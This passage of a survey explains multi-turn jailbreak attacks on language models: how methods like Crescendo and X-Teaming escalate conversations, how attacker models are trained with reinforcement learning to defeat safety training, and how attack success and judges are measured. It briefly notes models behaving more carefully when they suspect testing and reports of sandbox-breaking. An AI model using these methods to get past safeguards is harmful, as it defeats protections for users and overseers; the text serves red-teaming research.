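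The table places the attackers described so far and, for contrast, some further methods from the survey.

| Method | Escalates the dialogue | Refines the strategy | Branches | Splits across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foot-in-the-Door | yes | | | |
| Crescendo | yes | yes | | |
| GOAT | yes | yes | | |
| ActorAttack | yes | yes | | |
| X-Teaming | yes | yes | | |
| Tempest (tree search over conversations) | | yes | yes | |
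| Human red teamers in a 2024 collection | yes | yes | yes | |
| Prompt, Divide, and Conquer (splits a program into functions) | yes | yes | | yes |

The classification gives GOAT, ActorAttack and X-Teaming identical labels, although GOAT improvises, ActorAttack follows a script and X-Teaming does some of both. X-Teaming tries ten plans but doesn't count as branching, because the plans run independently and Li and colleagues require that information from one conversation guide another. By that standard, the IBM tactic of testing five candidate messages per turn probably would count as branching.

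The labels are more useful to someone building a monitor. Of the 45 methods in the survey, 34 stay within a single conversation, so a filter that reads the full history has all the evidence. Another eight branch, and three split the goal across sessions. To catch those eleven, a monitor would have to link several conversations to the same attack.

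## How is an attacker model trained?

A prompted attacker such as GOAT or X-Teaming depends on its instructions and the general ability of its underlying model. A trained attacker also learns from practice, usually through reinforcement learning.

### What training adds

In *MJ*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) argue for training a small attacker model because large proprietary models are expensive to run and their results are hard to reproduce. A developer can train the small model once and then use it cheaply as often as needed.

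Training also raises the success rate. *Not All Turns Matter* used Qwen2.5 3B, a small open model, as the attacker and gave it one attempt of up to five turns per goal. Averaged across three target models, it succeeded on 29% of goals before training, 72% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 85% after a refined version. X-Teaming, which used the much more capable GPT-4o as its attacker, reached 38%. The comparison favors the trained attackers because they were trained against the same models they were tested on, and the classifier that judged the test also supplied their training rewards. They still had higher success rates than X-Teaming under two other judges.

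Removing a capable model's refusals does not appear to be enough to make it a good attacker. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested several attackers against GPT-4.1, with at most five turns. Qwen2.5 14B achieved 60% of HarmBench goals with instructions alone, an uncensored version of it achieved 55%, and a version trained by reinforcement learning achieved 91%. An uncensored GPT-4o achieved 11.5%, or 35.5% when it followed the Crescendo method.

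### The learning problem

Reinforcement learning needs a state, an action and a reward. In the notation of the attack loop, the state before turn t is the goal and the conversation so far, (G, Hₜ₋₁), and the action is the attacker's next message, qₜ. The target's reply produces the next state, and the judge's score sₜ is the reward. Training adjusts the attacker to increase its expected total reward over a conversation, while the target stays fixed.

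Many systems simplify this by giving the whole conversation a single score. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) does so, although its attacker explores several possible continuations at each turn and drops the weak ones.

The score is more useful if it has intermediate values. An untrained attacker fails most of the time, and a judge that only gives 0 or 1 would give a flat refusal and a half-complete answer the same score.

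### Group-relative policy optimization

Most recent attackers learn through group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 to improve mathematical reasoning. GRPO judges each attempt against other attempts at the same task, so it doesn't need a second model to predict how well an attempt should go. For an attacker, it works like this:

1. The attacker holds K separate conversations with the target, all with the same goal.
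2. The judge gives each conversation a final score, Rᵢ.
3. Each conversation gets an advantage, aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ, where μ is the mean of the K scores and σ is their standard deviation.
4. Training makes the messages in conversations with a positive advantage more likely and those in conversations with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the attacker tries four times to get the walnut sauce recipe and the final scores are 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. The mean is 0.4. The squared differences from the mean are 0.25, 0.01, 0.09 and 0.09, which average 0.11, so the standard deviation is √0.11, or about 0.33.

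| Conversation | Final score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | +0.5 | +1.51 |
| 2 | 0.5 | +0.1 | +0.30 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.90 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.90 |

The second conversation revealed only half the recipe, but training still reinforces it slightly because the average was lower.

The full objective also limits how far the attacker can change in one step. Training maximizes

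(1/K) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ [ min(ρᵢₜ aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) aᵢ) − β D ].

Here Tᵢ is the number of turns in conversation i, and ρᵢₜ is the probability that the updated attacker would write the message at turn t, divided by the probability before the update. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, a message from the first conversation earns nothing more once it has become 1.2 times as likely. D measures how far the attacker has moved from its starting model, and β sets the price for moving. (In practice the ratio applies to each token; the version for whole messages is easier to read.)

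Scoring conversations relative to each other causes two problems. If all four conversations score 0.1, every difference from the mean is zero and the attacker learns nothing from them. If one scores 0.11 and the others 0.10, the first gets an advantage of 1.73, more than the 1.51 for the near-complete success in the table. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) reduces the second problem by adding 0.1 to σ. The advantage of the trivial improvement then falls to 0.07, while that of the near-complete success falls only to 1.16.

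### Dividing the credit between turns

The advantage aᵢ is the same for every turn in a conversation. Every message in the first conversation therefore gets +1.51, whether or not it helped persuade the target. Every message in the third gets −0.90, including any that would have worked if better messages had followed.

*Not All Turns Matter* tests how much each earlier turn matters by deleting one at a time from finished conversations. The attacker's last message stays the same, the target writes a new final reply to the shortened conversation, and the judge scores that reply. Deleting a turn made a successful attack fail in 47.1% of cases and made a failed attack succeed in 5.9%. The other deletions didn't change the outcome.

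These shares are rough. The target's replies are partly random, so a new reply can change the outcome even if the deleted turn was irrelevant. The opposite error occurs when two turns do the same job, because deleting either one changes nothing and both look unnecessary.

TRACE, the attacker in this study, uses the deletions to divide credit among the turns of a successful conversation. Suppose the first conversation had four turns, in which the attacker asked how nut sauces thicken, which allergens the house sauce contains, how many portions the kitchen makes, and what the storeroom should set out. The final score is 0.9. The scores after deletion are invented, and the redistribution is at half strength.

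| Deleted turn | New final score | Drop | Share of credit (average 1) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Thickening | 0.9 | 0 | 0.59 | +0.90 |
| 2. Allergens | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.59 | +2.39 |
| 3. Portions | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.82 | +1.24 |
| 4. Storeroom list | not deleted | | 1 | +1.51 |

The total is unchanged, but the question about allergens now gets more than twice the credit of the one about thickening. Deleting messages from failed conversations reveals little, so TRACE instead assigns more of the blame to messages that strayed from the goal or that were unusually harmful or harmless for their place in the conversation, compared with successful attacks on the same target. It also subtracts a small amount for each refusal.

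Park and colleagues divide credit among the attacker's messages without rerunning any conversations. Their judge scores every turn, and each message gets credit only for the score of the reply it drew and the sum of all later scores. Both are measured relative to the same turn in the other conversations.

There are two ways to combine the immediate and later scores. The static version standardizes them separately, then adds them with a fixed weight on the later score (1 in the main experiments). The dynamic version adds the raw scores from the current turn to the end, then standardizes the sum. The table shows both for the first message, assuming each of the four conversations had just two turns.

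| Conversation | Score on turn 1 | Score on turn 2 | Ordinary GRPO | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | +1.51 | +0.51 | +1.26 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | +0.30 | +1.30 | +0.63 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.90 | +0.10 | −0.63 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.90 | −1.90 | −1.26 |

Ordinary GRPO gives the first messages of conversations 3 and 4 the same credit. Both new versions give more to the first message of conversation 3, because it made some progress before the attack failed. The two versions differ on which opening ranks highest. The static version ranks conversation 2's highest, because it gives a difference of 0.2 on the first turn as much weight as the much larger differences on the second turn.

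That disagreement had little effect on the results. With three tries of up to five turns, the dynamic version succeeded on 98.3% of goals on average across four targets and the static version on 97.9%, compared with 86.6% for the best earlier method. However, most of the figures for earlier methods came from a previous paper, so the difference may not be due to credit assignment alone. *Not All Turns Matter* makes a cleaner comparison by starting from the same attacker and adding one component at a time. Average success rose from 72.4% with ordinary GRPO to 77.5% with the new credit for successful conversations, 81.6% with the new blame for failed ones, and 85.0% with the penalty for refusals.

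A developer could also reward each message only for the reply it gets, but the allergens question would then earn little because its value only becomes clear later. Bullwinkel and colleagues use this reward in their Microsoft attacker, along with a second reward for how well the messages build on each other.

### Writing the script in advance

*SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker to write all its messages before the conversation starts, much as ActorAttack does with prompting. The target's replies don't influence the messages, so the attacker has far fewer possibilities to explore. Training is also more efficient because the attacker can write the messages for many conversations at once. The judge scores only the target's last reply.

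Long attacks are prone to intent drift, in which the conversation moves from the harmful goal to something harmless. The target then answers without refusing, but the attack has failed. In one test on gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, ActorAttack avoided a refusal on 88.3% of goals, but a stricter judge rated only 6.5% as successes.

SEMA's reward is meant to prevent drift:

R = ½ × alignment × (risk + detail)

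All three parts of the reward run from 0 to 1. Alignment measures whether the reply answers the original request, risk measures how harmful it is, and detail measures how specific it is. In the restaurant, risk would be how much secret information the reply reveals. A thorough essay on walnut farming might get 0.1 for alignment, 0 for risk and 1 for detail, for a reward of 0.05. The real recipe might get 1, 0.9 and 0.9, for a reward of 0.9. Because alignment multiplies the rest, the attacker can't make up for a change of subject by adding detail.

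When Feng and colleagues removed alignment from the reward, the average success rate fell from 67.5% to 50.4%, even though the targets refused less often. When they rewarded the attacker only for avoiding refusals, it learned to ask completely harmless questions, which the targets never refused but which never led to a successful attack.

Even a reward tied to the goal depends on the judge's accuracy. Liu and colleagues at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia studied attacks on safeguards for financial services. Their judge, Claude Opus 4.8, sometimes recorded a success when the target had broken a different rule from the one under attack. In the restaurant example, this would be like recording the recipe as stolen when the attacker had only obtained the head chef's phone number. An attacker rewarded for such errors could learn to pursue whatever the target gives away most easily.

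One of the researchers reviewed 274 suspected false successes and found that the attacker had missed its goal in all of them. The researchers had selected these cases because the judge's explanations suggested a mismatch, so the number doesn't show how common the error is. A specialized scoring model rejected 223 of the 274. It also rejected about a third of the successes Opus had recorded in a more general collection, some of which may have been false too. The researchers didn't test whether using the scoring model during training would produce a better attacker.

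Training also has to deal with the attacker's own refusals, because a refusal leaves nothing useful to score.

### Learning when to stop

A script can't respond to a refusal, and it continues even after the target has fully complied. *SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker that reads each reply and then decides whether to stop or send another message. Most adaptive attackers leave that decision to a judge that scores every turn, but SEMA-Auto needs a judge only during training.

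With ordinary GRPO, within one or two updates the attacker either stopped after the first message every time or never stopped before the turn limit, and it didn't recover. The same starting model could end up doing either, depending on the random seed. Penalizing long conversations or rewarding correct stops mostly didn't help.

The worked example shows part of the reason. If the attacker ended the second conversation at a score of 0.5, that would be too early, but it would still get an advantage of +0.30 because the other attempts scored worse on average. GRPO only compares whole conversations, while the decision to stop depends on what the target has just said. Also, once the attacker never chooses to stop, it can't be rewarded for stopping.

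Feng and colleagues therefore use GRPO to teach the attacker what to write and supervised training to teach it when to stop. The correct decision at each turn is to stop if the judge scored the last reply at 0.9 or more, and otherwise to continue. The combined loss is L = L(attack) + α × L(decision), with α = 0.007. Before this stage, the attacker is also trained on example conversations with the correct decisions marked. On a balanced test where guessing would score 0.5, its decision accuracy rose from 0.60 without the decision loss to 0.92 at the highest α tested.

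The score required for success also determines how gradual the learned attack is. With a threshold of 0.7, conversations averaged 1.02 turns, so the attacker had almost stopped using multi-turn attacks. At 0.95, the average was 2.47. An attacker seems to learn escalation only if a partial answer isn't enough to earn the reward.

### Transfer to other targets

A developer would like to train an attacker once and use it against many models. The table compares the scripted and adaptive attackers on HarmBench goals, with one try each. Both were trained only against Llama 3.1 8B.

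| Target | SEMA | SEMA-Auto |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (used in training) | 73.0% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 77.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.5% | 90.6% |
| GPT-4o | 62.9% | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43.4% | 66.7% |

SEMA-Auto leads by 4.4 points on the familiar target and by 10 to 23 points on the others. This is consistent with reading the replies being helpful mainly when a target reacts in unfamiliar ways. However, SEMA-Auto could use ten turns while SEMA wrote seven, which may also explain some of the lead.

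Both attackers did better against Qwen2.5 3B and GPT-4.1 mini than against the model they were trained against. Success on a new target may therefore mean only that the target is weaker. Transfer to a stronger target can fail almost completely. The attacker that Park and colleagues trained against Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 85.2% of HarmBench goals against Qwen2.5 7B but only 1.2% against gpt-oss-20b, in single attempts judged by the last reply.

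In the same test, their reproduction of SEMA scored 0% against gpt-oss-20b, whereas Feng and colleagues had reported 39.0% with the same classifier and the same training target. The two tests used somewhat different sets of HarmBench goals, but that difference can't explain such a large gap. A published transfer rate may depend heavily on details of the setup, such as which model the attacker started from.

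Training on a stronger target helps in some cases. When Park and colleagues trained attackers directly against gpt-oss-20b, the attackers succeeded on 88% to 96% of goals against it and on 96% to 99% against the other models. The attackers had three tries, and a success on any turn counted, so these figures aren't comparable with the 1.2%. The attacker that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained against GPT-4.1 had success rates of 82% to 89% on three smaller models it had never attacked. But in *Not All Turns Matter*, an attacker trained only on gpt-oss-20b succeeded on 56.0% of goals against Llama 3.1 8B.

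Target models differ in how they react to an attack, as well as in how easily they comply. Against Qwen2.5 7B, TRACE could often recover from a refusal in the first two turns, but against gpt-oss-20b, an early refusal usually meant the attack failed. An attacker trained against only one of them learns tactics that may not work on the other.

Training on several targets reduces this problem. One version of TRACE trained on both gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.1 8B. Its average success rate across three targets was 87.1%, compared with 85.0% for three specialists that each attacked the model they had trained on. The mixed attacker had not trained on one of the three targets, Qwen2.5 7B, but still averaged 89.6% against it, close to the specialist's 90.9%. Within five tries per goal, it also succeeded on 96.7% of goals against GPT-4o and 93.1% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, training on several targets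 doesn't guarantee varied attacks, because GRPO tends to settle on a few framings that work. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect this also limits what a defender can learn from such an attacker.

For the most resistant models, Feng and colleagues stopped relying on transfer and trained a new attacker against each one. With one attempt per HarmBench goal, SEMA-Auto's attack success rate was 80.5% against gpt-oss-120b, 66.0% against Claude Haiku 4.5, 53.5% against GPT-5.4 and 38.4% against GPT-6 Astra. TRACE, retrained against GPT-6 Astra in the same way, reached only 3.8%. GRPO may be partly responsible, because when a target refuses nearly everything, most groups contain only failures with similar scores, and the attacker has very little to learn from.

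## How is an attack's success measured, and how vulnerable are current models?

Two companies that sell AI security tools tested GPT-5.2 with multi-turn attacks and got very different results. Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* (2025), a quick test on the day of the model's release, reports a success rate of 78.5%. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports 23.5%.

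Both figures could be correct, because an attack success rate depends not only on the target model but also on the goals, turn limit, number of retries, judge and stopping rule. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies and found that organizations differ on most of these choices, which makes models hard to compare.

### What the percentage counts

Suppose five attackers try to get the walnut sauce recipe and one succeeds. The success rate is 20% if researchers count attacks and 100% if they count goals. Studies that use HarmBench generally count goals. Conley and Chang count attacks (6,986 across 15 models), so the rate per goal from the same data could be much higher.

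Whether an attack counts as successful can depend on which replies the judge reads. If the assistant gives harmful instructions on the third turn and the attacker then changes the subject, a judge that reads every reply records a success, while one that reads only the last reply records a failure.

The choice of goals also affects the measured success rate. In Cisco's tests, multi-turn success ranged from 3.7% for bomb threats (54 attacks) to 61.3% for murder (75 attacks). These samples are small, but the gap is large enough that a different mix of categories would change a model's average considerably.

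### What retries add

A 10% chance per independent attempt becomes about 65% over ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰), but only if every goal is equally difficult. The same 10% average can come from very different sets of goals:

| Chance of success per attempt | One attempt | Five attempts | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for every goal | 10% | 41% | 65% |
| 20% for half the goals, 0% for the rest | 10% | 34% | 45% |
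| 100% for a tenth of the goals, 0% for the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The single-attempt rate therefore isn't enough to calculate the ten-attempt rate. Song and colleagues measured both on GPT-4.1 mini. A set of attack scripts written by human red teamers succeeded 40.2% of the time on one try and 55.7% within ten. The formula for equally difficult goals gives over 99% within ten tries, but most of the scripts that failed once kept failing.

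### Five attacks with the same budget

MT-JailBench, which Zhang and colleagues released in May 2026, runs different attacks under the same conditions. They tested five attacks on the same 159 HarmBench goals, first with each attack's original settings and up to 50 exchanges with the target. They then limited every attack to ten exchanges, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts.

They also compared each attack's own judge with a stricter standard that required three judges to agree. The judges from Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door answer yes or no. The third, which the other attacks use, scores replies on a five-point scale. The table shows the results against GPT-5.

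| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Original budget, three judges | Small budget, own judge | Small budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 20.8% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 12.0% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 37.7% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| ActorAttack | 35.2% | 25.8% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 19.0% | 24.8% | 18.3% |

Crescendo rises from last place in the first column to second in the final column, while Chain of Attack drops from first to third. Crescendo ranks first under the strict conditions on the other three targets, GPT-4o and two Llama 3 models from 2024.

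The same small budget limits some attacks more than others. Without restarts, X-Teaming can't try another plan and ActorAttack can't try another actor, while Crescendo loses little because it mostly works within one conversation. The comparison shows which attack does best in a single short conversation, but a patient attacker could still prefer X-Teaming.

The three-judge columns have a similar problem. An attack that stops as soon as a lenient judge approves may stop before a strict judge would. This may explain some of Foot-in-the-Door's drop from 71.1% to 12.0%, but the leniency of its judge still explains much of it. On Foot-in-the-Door's own conversations, the yes-or-no judge from Chain of Attack recorded less than half as many successes as Foot-in-the-Door's judge did.

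### Which parts of an attack matter

Zhang and colleagues divide an attack into five parts: the judge, the overall strategy, the writing of messages, the rewriting of failed messages, and flow control, which determines whether to continue, retry, restart or stop. Starting with Crescendo, they replaced one part at a time with the equivalent from another attack.

Message writing made the most difference. Replacing Crescendo's way of writing messages with another attack's lowered the success rate substantially, while changes to rewriting and flow control had moderate effects. Crescendo and X-Teaming write each message after reading the target's last reply, while the other three attacks prepare their messages in advance. This may be why Crescendo and X-Teaming did better, and it fits the earlier finding that an attacker that reasons over the whole conversation beats one with a fixed plan.

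The experiment tested only one sequence of the possible combinations. A message writer designed for X-Teaming's flow control might do badly inside Crescendo but well in its original setting, so a different starting point could change the ranking of parts.

Having many plans mattered less than X-Teaming's design suggests. Researchers ran Crescendo's message writer up to 15 times per goal, with one fixed strategy and a high degree of randomness, and compared it with X-Teaming's writer, which used a different plan each time. They kept the other parts the same. Crescendo reached a high success rate within the first few runs, while X-Teaming took longer to reach about the same level. X-Teaming's opening messages were slightly more varied, but most of that difference disappeared over the rest of the conversation. Much of the benefit of having many plans may come from making many attempts.

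Finally, they combined Crescendo's message writing with X-Teaming's rewriting and flow control to make CrescendoX, which beat both original methods on 19 of 21 targets. The exceptions were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, where plain Crescendo reached ten and five more goals, respectively, out of 159. Differences that small could be due to chance.

### How reliable are the judges?

The 84.5% agreement between X-Teaming's verifier and HarmBench's classifier is hard to interpret without knowing how often the two would agree by chance. If each independently labeled 90% of conversations successful, they would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), compared with 50% if each labeled half of them successful.

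Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the judges agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agree. With 84.5% agreement, kappa is 0.14 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. So when an attack nearly always succeeds, the raw agreement rate is weak evidence that its judge is accurate.

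Song and colleagues compared automated judges with people and found that a judge's accuracy depends heavily on the target model. For replies from Llama 3.1 8B, Llama Guard's labels matched people's 92.6% of the time, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.83. For Qwen3 8B, the labels matched 79.2% of the time, but kappa was only 0.12, and Llama Guard flagged more than half of the replies that people considered harmless.

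A GPT model used as the judge had the opposite problem. It agreed with people on 91.3% of replies from GPT-4.1 mini but only 13.4% of those from a small DeepSeek model, where it raised no false alarms and missed most of the harmful replies. These errors can reverse the ranking of two targets:

| Target | Success rate according to Llama Guard | Success rate according to the GPT judge |
|---|---|---|
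| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 83.3% | 26.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 74.8% | 80.4% |

Each retry gives the judge another chance to record a false success. Suppose a judge wrongly approves 2% of failed attempts and the attacker stops at the first approval. If every attempt fails, the judge will still record a success for about 18% of goals within ten attempts (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and about 64% within fifty. This assumes the errors are independent, which they probably aren't, but even a fairly accurate judge can substantially inflate the success rate of an attack that allows many attempts. A judge that played no part in the attack should recheck the recorded successes.

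### Scoring every round

A single success rate also doesn't show how a conversation developed. *ADVERSA*, from March 2026, uses three judges to score every reply from 1 (a flat refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The attack succeeds when the median of the three scores is at least 4. The study tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, which also served as the judges.

Four of the 15 conversations succeeded, three of them in the first round with a 5 from every judge. In the other successful conversation, GPT-5.2 refused at first, and the judges scored that reply 1, 2 and 1. The attacker then presented the same request as a security training exercise, and the next reply scored 4, 5 and 4.

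Most of the judges' disagreements were about whether a reply was a flat refusal or a softer one that acknowledged the topic, which doesn't affect the success rate because both count as failures. In several other rounds, though, one judge's verdict alone would have given a false result. All three judges saw only the latest reply, so they could have missed a goal that the attacker reached across several replies.

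The scores in the unsuccessful conversations varied early on and settled at 1 or 2 by rounds six to ten. *ADVERSA* suggests that the targets may have recognized the attack and become more careful. At least two other explanations are possible. Conversations that succeeded early had already ended, so only the harder ones remained. The attacker may also have become weaker, since it was trained on single messages. In preliminary runs of up to 30 turns, it gradually abandoned its goal and began thanking the target for its thoughtful insights.

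With 15 conversations, a 95% confidence interval for the 26.7% success rate runs from about 8% to 55%. The study can't rank the three models, but its method would be informative with a larger sample and a better attacker.

### What developers report about their newest models

In Anthropic's multi-turn tests, newer models are not reliably safer than their predecessors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did better than Claude Opus 5 in conversations about biological weapons and worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5.

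Comparing several generations of models is harder because the tests change. In June 2026, Anthropic updated its surveillance tests to keep up with new attack methods, so results from before and after may not be comparable. Results also depend on the setting. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with claude.ai's safety instructions than on its own, in both single-turn and multi-turn tests.

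OpenAI tests its models on a set of difficult conversations called Production Benchmarks. According to the GPT-5 system card, these conversations are highly multi-turn, and language models judge the responses. OpenAI built the GPT-5.6 version around cases that its existing models handled poorly, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. The error rates also don't directly measure resistance to an attacker that adapts to each reply. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from users and human red teamers, with fewer unnecessary refusals.

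Attack success is also harder to measure because models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the Claude models that Anthropic released in November voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' behavior in real use harder to predict. If a target is more careful when it suspects a test, its measured attack success rate will be lower than the rate in real use.

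### What outside tests show

Conley and Chang's report is a vendor's own measurement, and they reused the success labels from Cisco's existing test data without rechecking them. Four of the models they tested also appear in MT-JailBench, which used the five-point judge and a controlled budget for these results.

| Target | Cisco, all attacks | Crescendo | X-Teaming | CrescendoX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
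| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 21.4% | 0.6% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0% | 30.8% | 3.1% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.4% | 62.9% | 40.3% | 63.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 43.5% | 49.7% | 62.3% | 81.1% |

Each model's rates vary widely across the columns, but both Claude models have lower rates than Gemini and Grok in every column. This ordering is more reliable than any single percentage. It applies to models from late 2025, and filters around the models may explain some of the difference, since the researchers accessed the models through their makers' own services.

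A model can resist most ready-made attacks and still be easy to attack in other ways. X-Teaming achieved only one of 159 goals against Claude Haiku 4.5, whereas SEMA-Auto, after training against that model, succeeded on 66.0% with one attempt per goal. The gap is smaller for GPT-5.4, where the success rate was 24.7% in Cisco's tests and 53.5% for SEMA-Auto.

Among the other newer models in Cisco's tests, attacks succeeded 16.2% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 13.4% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. With roughly 466 attacks per model, each figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance. A setting can matter more than the choice between such models. Attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 88.3% of the time with reasoning off, about twice the rate with it on.

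Conley and Chang also emphasize the difference between single-turn and multi-turn results. The attack success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7% with single prompts to 24.7% in conversations, but the rate against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite fell from about 34% to 7.9%. An attacker with several turns could always open with the best single prompt, so more turns shouldn't make an attack less successful. The drop suggests that the two sets of attacks differed in difficulty or content, which may also explain part of the rise for GPT-5.4.

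For the newest models, the most informative figures still come from attackers trained against them, such as SEMA-Auto's 38.4% success rate against GPT-6 Astra. TRACE did far worse against the same model, so the result depends heavily on the attacker. If the judge's verdicts are right, even SEMA-Auto's figure is better read as a lower bound on what a stronger or more persistent attacker could achieve.

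## How do attacker models compare with human attackers?

When an attacker model fails against a target, a skilled person might still succeed. In a study at Scale AI, a data company that also red-teams models commercially, Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, had experienced red teamers attack four hardened models in conversation. (They are a different team from the Li and colleagues who surveyed 45 multi-turn attacks.)

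### Thirty minutes per attempt

Most of the red teamers had already tested at least three leading language models before release. All were native English speakers from the United States or Canada with a university degree, and a minority had studied chemistry, biology or cybersecurity.

They worked through 240 HarmBench goals in an ordinary chat window. They could choose between three levels of randomness in the replies, but they couldn't see inside the model or edit what it had written. Each goal went through up to four stages:

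1. A red teamer had 30 minutes and then rated the result as failed, partially successful or fully successful.
2. If the result was only partially successful, a second red teamer started from scratch without seeing the first attempt.
3. A reviewer checked each claimed full success. If the reviewer rejected it, a third red teamer started again and a second reviewer checked the new result.
4. GPT-4o judged the conversations that the reviewers had approved. It could only remove successes, not add any.

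A goal could therefore get up to three people and 90 minutes.

All four defenses were built on Llama 3 8B. Two of them, circuit breakers and the proprietary model CYGNET, use similar mechanisms. Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains a model to behave safely while its internal representations are disturbed. DERTA trains a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful reply. For comparison, the researchers ran six automated attacks on the three open models.

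| Defense | People | Best single automated attack | Any of the six automated attacks | Average time of a human success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% | 13.9 minutes |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% | 17.3 minutes |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% | 12.6 minutes |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% | 16.5 minutes |

Human attackers beat the six automated attacks combined by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points on the open defenses. The zeros for CYGNET come from its developers' own tests, which may have given the model different instructions, so the human and automated results for CYGNET aren't directly comparable.

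The automated results also poorly predicted how the defenses would fare against people. The six automated attacks succeeded 8.3% of the time against circuit breakers and 10.0% against LAT, but people succeeded about 24 percentage points more often against LAT than against circuit breakers.

The judging probably didn't inflate the human results. After human reviewers approved the human attackers' successes, GPT-4o rejected 6% to 12% of them. For the automated attacks, GPT-4o judged the replies first and a person checked those it flagged. The reviewers also checked a sample of 100 replies that GPT-4o had judged harmless and found none that were harmful.

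### People, or just more turns?

The study changed two things at once, the kind of attacker and the number of turns:

| | One message | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Automated attacks | Tested | Not tested |
| People | Not tested separately | Tested |

All six automated attacks put everything into a single message, although some, such as PAIR, rewrite it after each failure. Crescendo would have filled the empty cell in the top row, but its code wasn't public at the time. Li, Han and colleagues warn against reading the results as a one-to-one comparison or as proof that human red teaming is superior.

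Their data suggest that the extra turns mattered a great deal. Of the successful conversations on HarmBench goals, 91.62% took more than one turn. Across the four defenses, people succeeded in 685 of 960 cases, so they succeeded in a single turn in only about 6% of all cases. That rate is close to that of the best single automated attack on circuit breakers and on LAT. It is a lower bound on what people could achieve in one turn, because nobody asked the red teamers to finish in one message.

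However, Ha and colleagues condensed 537 of these human conversations into single prompts, which worked about as well as the originals on several other models. People may need the conversation much more to find an attack that works than to deliver it.

Later work gives a rough estimate for the untested case, an automated attacker that can use multiple turns. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that 54.2% of automated Crescendo attacks got through circuit breakers on the same base model, where people had reached 51.7% of goals. The two studies didn't match their goals or budgets, so this doesn't show that Crescendo is as effective as a person, but it does show that multiple turns could close most of the gap between automated single-turn attacks (5.4%) and people (51.7%).

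The 2024 study also didn't give people and automated attacks equal budgets. People had a time limit but could send as many messages as they liked, while the automated attacks had a fixed number of steps. Two of the six automated attacks also used the model's weights, which people couldn't see. Human red teaming cost orders of magnitude more, so a comparison at equal cost could come out differently.

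The study is good evidence that a defense can resist single-message attacks and still fail within 15 minutes of conversation. It doesn't show that people outperform today's multi-turn attacker models.

### Closer comparisons

*Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, also from Scale AI, comes closer to a direct test. Kritz, Robinson and colleagues (2025) first jailbreak a model so that it agrees to act as a red teamer, then have it attack other models and learn from its failed attempts. Scale AI describes the result as a sustained multi-turn attack. In the first version of the paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were the best attackers, with success rates of 93.0% and 91.0% on HarmBench goals against GPT-4o.

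In a later version of their study, Kritz and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached a 97.5% success rate against GPT-4o, which they say matches expert human red teamers. But GPT-4o is a weak test of the difference between model and human attackers, because strong attackers all score close to 100% against it (X-Teaming reached 94.3%), leaving almost no room for a better one to stand out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be a more informative target, since the best attacker in Kritz and colleagues' study, OpenAI's o3, succeeded on only 60.5% of goals against it.

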